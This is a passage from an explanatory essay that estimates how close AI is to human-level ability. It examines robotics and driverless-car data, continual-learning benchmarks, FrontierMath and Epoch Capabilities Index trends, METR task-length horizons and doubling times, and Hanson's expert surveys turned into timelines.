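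Later simulations also show how much robots depend on familiar conditions. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose robot models on tabletop tasks, and all four did worse when conditions differed from their training. The success rate of the team's own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. In *RoboLab* (2026), most models did worse as the number of objects in the scene increased.

Robots do best where people can control the surroundings. Figure's humanoid robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That rate of about 72 parts an hour is useful, but the robot did only one job in one place.

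### Driverless cars

Driving also depends on perception and movement, yet driverless cars now seem to crash much less often than people do. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, publishes a comparison covering more than 270 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo reports the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the approximate totals.

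| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,025 | About 185 | 82% |
| Airbag goes off | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The 95% figure depends on only about three crashes. Even if the human estimate were exact, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99% because of chance. Deaths are even rarer, so there are still too few miles to show much about them separately.

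Waymo calculated all of these figures itself, so Stanford HAI advises caution. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. But *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

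The comparison is also narrow, because it covers only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, none of which has long, snowy winters, and Waymo takes its human crash rates from surface streets. The average driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Crash rates leave out other failures, such as a car that stops and blocks the road. Still, the differences are so large that Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate.

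Rivière and Denain explain why self-driving is further along than robotic housework. A robot can harmlessly drift ten centimetres off course while crossing a room, but reaching for a glass requires more precision. A vehicle also mostly avoids touching things, so it doesn't have to judge how hard to grip them. The success of driverless cars is therefore weak evidence that robots will soon wash up. Driverless cars also took a long time to develop, and Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

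### Training, context and lasting learning

A warehouse worker who drops a box will usually hold the next one differently. Whether a machine can learn from its mistakes this way depends on where it stores what it has learned.

A language model gets most of its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The developer then usually freezes the weights. In use, the model can also draw on its context window, the text available to it during one session.

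Suppose someone tells an AI office assistant on Monday that invoices over £500 need two signatures. The instruction is in its context window, so it can follow the rule for the rest of the session. On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty window, so the rule is lost. A new employee would still remember it, and after a few months would also be better at the job overall.

There are two ways to make the learning last. The developer can train the model further, which changes its weights. But this can damage what the model already knows, a problem that researchers found in 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. The other way is for the harness to save a note and put it into the context window on Tuesday. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both with one formula:

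(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness has saved outside them, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. If the weights are frozen, only s changes.

### Testing whether agents improve

The older memory tests consist mostly of questions about past conversations. LoCoMo covers very long ones, while LongMemEval also checks whether a system keeps track of facts that change and indicates when the record doesn't contain the answer. These tests measure recall, but an agent could recall its mistakes perfectly and still repeat them. ARC-AGI-3 does test learning, but only within a single game.

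Researchers have recently started testing whether agents improve from one task to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several of these tests. LifelongAgentBench (2025) uses tasks that build on one another, SWE-Bench-CL (2025) uses a sequence of programming problems from the same project, and FutureSim (2026) has agents forecast world events as the news comes in.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) were particularly careful to separate learning from existing ability. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores more for using fewer. An agent that works out how the database is organised should need fewer searches over time. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has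 learned is now wrong.

They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every question. The gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If an agent scores 20% without experience and 40% with it, the gain is 20/80, or 25%. The table gives the average gain over the six tasks for three models with different kinds of memory.

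| Model | Full history in context | Notes the model writes | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Mem0 automatically saves facts and retrieves the ones that seem relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That seems too strong, since Mem0 tied with the full history on GPT-5.4, notes did slightly better than the full history on Gemini, and the margins of error were several points. The tasks are also fairly short, with tens of problems each. The full history of a year's work would be far too long for a context window, so an agent in a real job would need a way to choose what to keep.

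A good employee would have avoided many of the failures. Agents stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. On a task about medical studies, they hardly learned at all, apparently because they fell for misleading correlations.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on longer work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a computer chip's design, then investigates a bug, adapts the fix, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Each assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass and move on to the next.

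The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It had two attempts at each assignment, with feedback after the first.

These scores look like evidence of poor learning, but the rules explain much of the drop.

| Assignment | Tasks in which Opus 5 got this far and passed | Pass rate among those that reached it |
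|---|---|---|
| First | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Second | 56.7% | 66% |
| Third | 39.2% | 69% |
| Fourth | 33.3% | 85% |
| Fifth | 23.3% | 70% |

After the first assignment, the pass rate shows no clear trend. Later assignments have more criteria, so a steady rate could mean that the agent was learning, or that it reached the later assignments only in the easier tasks. The paper acknowledges that another test is needed, in which the agent loses its saved knowledge before each task. Without that test, the exam can't separate learning from professional ability.

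Neither test gives a human score. Even a quick learner would need some searches to learn how the database works, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean the best system learns a quarter as well as a person. Both tests came out before the newest models.

### Whether saved notes count as learning

The systems in both tests had frozen weights, so everything they learned had to be in the context window or in outside storage, similar to the diaries and manuals people rely on. Some researchers regard this as real learning, and *Continual Learning Exam* defines it that way. It would also satisfy DeepMind's rule that a test should measure what a system can do rather than how it does it.

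Outside storage can hold skills as well as facts. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) stored a robot's skills in programs and tested them before and after a round of improvement. The tests used object layouts that were hidden during that round. Success at stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86.4%, and at folding clothes from 40.9% to 59.1%, but making toast stayed at 28.9%. Average success on the ten tasks meant to test generalisation rose from 26% to 55%.

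The opposing view is that notes only work around the problem. A model with frozen weights starts every session with the same abilities and must reconstruct everything else from what it reads. Someone who has spent years repairing clocks knows much that they couldn't write down. The harness also has to select what to save before anyone knows what will matter, and it can save mistakes. Asawa and colleagues found that stored memories often made results worse, because agents generalised too far or relied on outdated information.

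So far, the evidence fits the second view somewhat better. Saved experience clearly helps, but most of the possible improvement is still missing. Better notes might close the gap. Neither test included updating the weights, so the results don't show whether that would work any better. The most useful next experiment would probably give the same sequence of tasks to agents with notes, agents with updated weights and people new to the job.

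### Which of these abilities "human-level" requires

| Ability | If the definition includes the body | If it excludes the body |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects and doing housework | Required | Not required |
| Driving | Required if the definition covers all ordinary work | Not required |
| Long-term memory | Required | Required |
| Learning from experience | Required | Required under most definitions |

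The OECD's proposed standard includes physical ability, where its experts rated AI at only level 2 in 2024. The AGI Score leaves out physical ability but counts memory storage, on which the rated models scored zero. DeepMind's list includes memory and learning but gives physical skill only a small part.

A reviewer interested only in office work can therefore leave out robots, but not memory or learning. An assistant that has to be told about the two signatures every morning would fall short of an ordinary employee, however well it did on its first day.

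## Measuring how fast scores rise

The straight-line estimate from the invented letter and parcel tests divides the remaining gap by the yearly gain, so a reviewer also has to measure how fast machines are improving. The simplest measure is the number of percentage points gained per year on one benchmark. Researchers have also put many benchmarks on a common scale and measured progress by how long the tasks that machines can complete would take a person.

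### Points per year on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. When Tier 4, the most difficult part, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%.

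For scores S₁ and S₂ at times t₁ and t₂, the pace is

(S₂ − S₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

The score rose 92.6 points in 14 months, or about 79 points a year. A related measure is the benchmark's lifetime, the time from its release to saturation, which was also about 14 months. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to last between one and three years.

Neither number is much use for forecasting. If scores kept rising at 79 points a year, they would pass 100%, the maximum score, in under two weeks. A test's lifetime also depends on how hard its designers made it, and scores can stay near zero for years before models saturate the test in months.

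The two scores also come from different versions of the test. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of them and removed another 7. It keeps two problems public and scores models on the rest, so the early results cover 48 problems and the later ones 41. Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers out of 41.

Other conditions changed too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem. Two months later, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one problem. Some early scores were also low for technical reasons. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, but connection errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong.

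Correcting a test can make progress seem to speed up. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. On that figure, the best score rose by about 50 points a year before March and about 120 afterwards. But GPT-5.4 Pro took the uncorrected test, where it solved 18 of 48 problems. If all 18 were among the 30 or so problems that later needed no changes, it solved about 60% of those, and the score at the test's launch would become about 8%. The best score would then have risen by about 78 points a year before March and 75 after it, so progress would not have sped up. That is an extreme assumption, since models may have solved some of the faulty problems. Still, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, notes that scores rose across the board on the corrected set while the rankings stayed much the same.

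OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. These results show no sign that access helped, though the samples are small.

### Why equal points are not equal gains

A gain of ten points is usually harder to achieve near the ends of the scale than in the middle. At 5%, a model is failing almost everything, so even a large improvement may bring only a few problems within reach. At 95%, it has few problems left to gain. Researchers often describe this with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. If x is the model's ability relative to the test, its expected score is

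p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and so x = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% gives x = 0, 5% gives −2.94, and 95% gives +2.94, so going from 5% to 50% is the same distance as going from 50% to 95%. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 to x, which is exactly twice (before rounding) the 0.41 added by going from 50% to 60%.

The table applies this to Tier 4. The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the Claude Fable 5 score comes from Digital Applied.

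| Model | Date | Score | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | July 2025 | About 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | About 88%, corrected set | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6%, corrected set | 3.7 |

Astra scores only about 10 points higher than Fable 5, but this is a larger gain in x than the 25 points between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. It is also much less certain. If Astra had missed two problems instead of one, its x would have been 0.7 lower, at 3.0.

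### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids relying on any single test by combining many benchmarks, so that new ones take over as old ones saturate. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores together.

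Overlapping results make the comparison possible. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, and a later model, B, scores 90% on it and 50% on a new one. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, B is 11 points more capable than A (ln 9 / 0.2). The new test is also 11 points harder than the old one, even though A never took it.

The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI gives two tests the same difficulty, 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A 15-point improvement centred on that difficulty would take a model from 35% to 65% on WeirdML and from 17% to 83% on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only one of these tests could badly misjudge how much had changed.

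The numbers have no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The other values below come from Epoch AI's list of record scores, except GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130, by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
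| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150, by definition |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The pace is again the difference in scores divided by the time. Scores rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 15 points a year.

The index has some of the faults of the tests it combines. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks and may publish only flattering scores, so it also runs its own tests and collects independent results. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the method, suggests that the method may overestimate it, because few models yet score well enough to locate the steep part of the curve.

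A single number also hides differences between domains. Astra scored 170 on a mathematics index and 164 on a software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The index's main weakness for judging the distance to human level is that it has no human score for comparison. Adding one would be difficult because most adults can solve simple picture puzzles but would do badly on PhD-level science questions. Many models have had the opposite pattern, so no single value of C would describe both. High scores also don't establish that a model has reached human level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

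### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, a 90% acceleration. It also finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's measure of task length. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1.

The early scores are uncertain, which weakens the evidence for acceleration. In the analysis that reported the 90% figure, GPT-4 scored 125.8, with a plausible range of 115–133. If its true score was 115, the best score rose by 12 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to the later pace. A later edition of the data narrows the range to 121–130. Even a score of 121 gives a rise of only about 7 points a year, so the evidence for acceleration looks stronger than it did.

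Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a fuller test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the current growth rate.

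The fourth measure came from WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts on that test and no outside tools, which may make it unlike the problems that developers train on. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of improvement could easily have been missed.

The three measures that sped up consist mainly of mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both, so both suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI warns that models may not have improved as much on tasks without such checks.

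A more basic objection is that the ECI has equal steps only because the method assumes that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. One could stretch the upper part of the scale, reshape the curves to match, and fit the same scores equally well, but the pattern of acceleration would be different. METR's results are useful here because they are in hours, a unit that can't be stretched this way. The case for a speed-up in mathematics and programming therefore seems fairly strong, but the 90% figure depends on the method. A sudden change in one month is probably also a simplification, as Epoch AI says of its own approach.

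Progress may have sped up further since then. Globaia, a website that summarises research, reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. The benchmark part used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### How METR measures task length

METR asks how long a task would take a skilled person, and how long a task can be before a model is as likely to fail as to succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it has four steps:

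1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks. METR takes an average of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if nobody has a reliable time.
2. A model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it can process.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

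If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h / t))).

The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). This slope predicts that a model with a two-hour horizon will succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

These horizons are averages over different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

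The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can run unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them at the same time.

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is about a fifth of the 50% horizon when β = 0.6. METR credits Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, with the observation that success should fall exponentially, rather than along a logistic curve, if longer tasks are hard because they have more steps. Errors in planning compound in the same way. The table compares the logistic and exponential curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

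| Success required | Logistic curve | Same risk of failure every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### Doubling times

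If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ in a time Δt, the doubling time is

Δt / log₂(h₂ / h₁).

The 2025 paper gives OpenAI's o3, released that April, a horizon of about 110 minutes. Globaia puts the latest point on METR's chart at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, up from 2 seconds in 2019. Between the o3 and April 2026 measurements, the horizon doubled 3.2 times in 12 months, or once every 3.7 months. This rate is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks during that year and corrected an error in its fitting method.

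Estimates over longer periods show slower growth. The paper found a doubling about every seven months from 2019. The writer Dror Poleg used METR's results file to estimate a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update of January 2026, gives about three and a half months for recent models. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at a seven-month doubling time and about tenfold at three and a half months.

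METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. Once a model succeeds at about half of the longest tasks, there are few or no harder ones for finding where its success rate drops below 50%. Suppose ten tasks take about 16 hours each. With β = 0.6, completing six of them instead of five raises a model's horizon from 16 hours to about 26.

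### From 16 hours to a working month

A reviewer might ask when models will be able to do a month of work, or about 167 hours. If T is the doubling time, the wait from a 16-hour horizon is

T × log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 × T.

| Success required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 14 months | About 24 months |
| 80% | About 23 months | About 40 months |

Counting from April 2026, the first row gives mid-2027 or spring 2028. The second row, which assumes that the slope stays at 0.6, shows that the required reliability can matter almost as much as the trend. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon was already 26 hours, the 14 months would shrink to 11.

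The calculation also assumes that horizons keep growing exponentially. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But a curve that will later level off also looks exponential at first, so this is limited evidence about the next two years. The forecast is also hard to check along the way, because a four-month doubling time implies a horizon of more than 50 hours by late November 2026, far beyond METR's longest tasks.

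Even a correct forecast would apply to a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, and a program can score them. The people whose times METR used were new to each task, so a one-month task on its scale is one that would take a newly hired freelancer a month. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. Ordinary jobs also involve colleagues and unclear goals, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

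### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025 METR used nine existing benchmarks to see whether other domains followed the same trend. It usually had only published scores, and for several tests it had to estimate the human times. For self-driving, it had to use a separate method that measures how long a car runs between failures.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
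| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Computer use was improving as fast as software but from a much lower starting point. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or almost two years at four months per doubling. Part of the gap may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the developers of OSWorld, a computer-use test, traced 75% of the failures they examined. Epoch AI draws the same contrast using OSWorld's human scores. People completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Those systems could already do software tasks that take people an hour. All these figures are from 2025, and current models are much better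 at computer use.

For video, length hardly affected difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't show that the model can do 16-hour tasks, because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it. METR therefore recommends reporting the plain score where longer tasks aren't clearly harder.

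METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slowing, but it expects time horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tests barely cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also points out that the date of full automation depends on the last skills that machines acquire. The 20-month doubling time for self-driving may therefore be a better guide to that date than the four-month doubling time for software.

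### How the choice of tests affects the trend

Researchers usually write tests that current models fail but later ones might pass, and stop using them once models pass. Such tests tend to show fast progress whatever is happening elsewhere. Epoch AI lists unsaturated benchmarks among those it prefers for the ECI, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven additions to the index in July. Replacing old tests is sensible, but it means nearly every published graph starts low and climbs steeply.

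A steep climb doesn't require any acceleration. On the ECI's curve, a test that researchers release when the best model scores 5% and retire when it scores 95% lasts

5.9 / (α × r) years,

where r is the yearly gain in ECI points. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a steady 15 points a year, that is 1.9 years. Researchers could replace such a test every two years indefinitely, and each graph would look like a breakthrough.

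The choice of domain is harder to correct for. Suppose researchers could write two tests on which models now score 5%. In one, models solve programming problems that a computer marks in seconds. In the other, they settle disputes between colleagues, and people need weeks to judge the results. Researchers are far more likely to publish the first, and developers can easily train on similar problems. METR thinks it plausible that benchmarks mostly cover domains where progress is about to happen, in which case its own trends would overstate the rate of progress. Self-driving was the only domain in its comparison that didn't rely on a benchmark, and it improved the slowest. This kind of selection would produce that result, though a single case is weak evidence.

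Selecting individual questions that models get wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam did, has a similar effect. The newest mathematics test, FrontierMath Erdős, raises a different difficulty. Epoch AI announced it on 1 September 2026, with 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. No person had solved any of them as of August. A rising score would show that machines were getting better at mathematics, but not that they were getting closer to human level.

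## Turning experts' estimates of progress into years

All of these measures depend on which tests people chose to write. A reviewer can avoid this by asking people who have spent decades in a subfield how far it has come, since they can also judge abilities that have no good test. Robin Hanson began collecting such answers in 2012 in *AI Progress Estimate*, and simple arithmetic converts each one into a number of years.

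### Hanson's question

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and is now an economist. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI and thought about what had changed in about twenty years. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges found only 26.7% of the sentences true, and 7.9% described an important event in the video. He considered the program good work on a very hard problem.

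He guessed that over the previous twenty years, AI research on probability had covered 5% to 10% of the distance that had remained to human-level ability, and he had noticed no acceleration. A few colleagues with equally long careers roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked researchers in other subfields the same question.

Suppose a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years. Its speed is f/T per year and 1 − f of the distance is left, so at the same speed

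remaining years = (1 − f) / (f / T) = T(1 − f) / f.

This is the same straight-line estimate, (H − S) / r, with an expert's judgement in place of both the benchmark and the human baseline. With T = 20, an answer of 5% gives 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years, 10% gives 180 years and 20% gives 80 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries.

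When the fraction is small, slight changes in it greatly change the result. An answer of 4% gives 480 years, while 6% gives 313. It is hard to believe that anyone can judge to the nearest percentage point how much work remains on a problem nobody has solved.

Hanson asked about each field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. This avoids the selection bias that makes benchmark trends look steep. But he mostly asked people he met at conferences and talks, so the sample is small and haphazard.

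| Subfield | Researcher and year | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Hanson and colleagues, 2012 | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Less than 1% | Not given | More than 1,980 |
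| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | Faster | More than 1,980 |
| Early stages of human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
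| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | Not given | More than 3,980 |

Two researchers also told him that constraint satisfaction had reached human level twenty years earlier. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in making a timetable without clashes.

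Cardie and Kautz judged the same subfield over nearly the same period, but their estimates of 20% and 10% progress imply human-level language in 2093 and 2196. Experts can evidently agree fairly closely about past progress and still differ by a century on the date, because both estimates leave most of the work to be done.

### AI Impacts' extrapolations

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the formula to these answers and to a larger set from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. In that survey, researchers estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they started working in it. AI Impacts left out four people who said their area had already reached human-level ability.

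| Answers used | Number of people | Median wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

The 372 years are simply what a 5% answer from 2012 gives, less the eight years up to 2020.

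These dates assume that AI will keep progressing at the average speed people have observed so far, and that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. A stricter standard would require even the slowest subfield to reach human level, as in the example of letters and parcels. Based on Husfeldt's answer, that would take thousands of years. AI Impacts also points out that some necessary subfields may not exist yet, so nobody could report on them.

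In the 2016 answers, people who named a broad area, such as machine learning as a whole, gave answers that imply a median wait of 32 years, while those who named a narrow one, such as robotics, gave answers that imply 44 years. This is odd, because if human-level machine learning includes human-level robotics, it should not arrive first. The difference may not be reliable, since AI Impacts puts 69 people in one group and 70 in the other, a total of 139, but used only 107 answers.

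AI Impacts notes that the same respondents also gave a direct estimate, with a median of 40 years from 2016, which is again 2056. Because the same people answered both questions, the match suggests that their views were roughly consistent, but not that they were right.

### What happens if progress speeds up

Of the two assumptions, steady speed probably matters more. Suppose the speed of progress doubles every d years, so that after t years it is v₀ × 2^(t/d). Adding up the progress made at every moment from 0 to t gives

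k(2^(t/d) − 1), where k = v₀d / ln 2.

After T years this equals f, the fraction the expert reports. After a further x years it equals 1, the whole distance. Dividing one equation by the other removes k:

(2^((T + x)/d) − 1) / (2^(T/d) − 1) = 1 / f.

Solving for x gives

x = d × log₂(1 + (2^(T/d) − 1) / f) − T.

For f = 5%, T = 20 and a doubling every 10 years, the bracket is 1 + 3/0.05 = 61. Its base-2 logarithm is 5.93, so x = 59.3 − 20, or about 39 years. With a doubling every 5 years, the bracket is 301 and x is about 21 years.

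The 5-year case is easy to check by hand. If the first five years bring one unit of progress, the next three five-year periods bring 2, 4 and 8 units, for a total of 15 in twenty years. If those 15 units are 5% of the distance, the whole distance is 300 units. The following twenty years bring 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 240 units, which raises the total to 255, and the remaining 45 take about another year.

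| Progress in 20 years | Steady speed | Speed doubles every 10 years | Speed doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years | 62 years | 33 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 39 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 20 years | 11 years |

At a steady speed, a subfield that is 1% of the way to human level needs about 25 times as long to get there as one that is 20% of the way. If speed doubles every five years, it needs only three times as long. Errors in the experts' percentages therefore matter much less when progress accelerates, but an error in the doubling time matters a great deal.

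Slowing down has an even larger effect. If speed halves every ten years, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance in the first twenty years will never cover more than 6.7%. Meese and Rossi both told Hanson that their subfields had slowed.

Most of the evidence suggests that progress has accelerated. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% thought it had been faster in the first half (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). But the median career was six years long, and "faster" is compatible with either doubling time in the table. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine people who answered reported acceleration. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one, although the table beneath it marks four.

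Acceleration also explains part of the gap between experienced researchers and newcomers. Suppose speed doubles every five years and someone with twenty years in a subfield correctly reports 5%. Progress over the four five-year periods was 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or 15 in total. A newcomer who arrived five years ago has seen only the last 8 units, which is 2.7% of the distance that was left at the time. The formula gives 380 years from the veteran's answer and 178 from the newcomer's, although human level is 21 years away.

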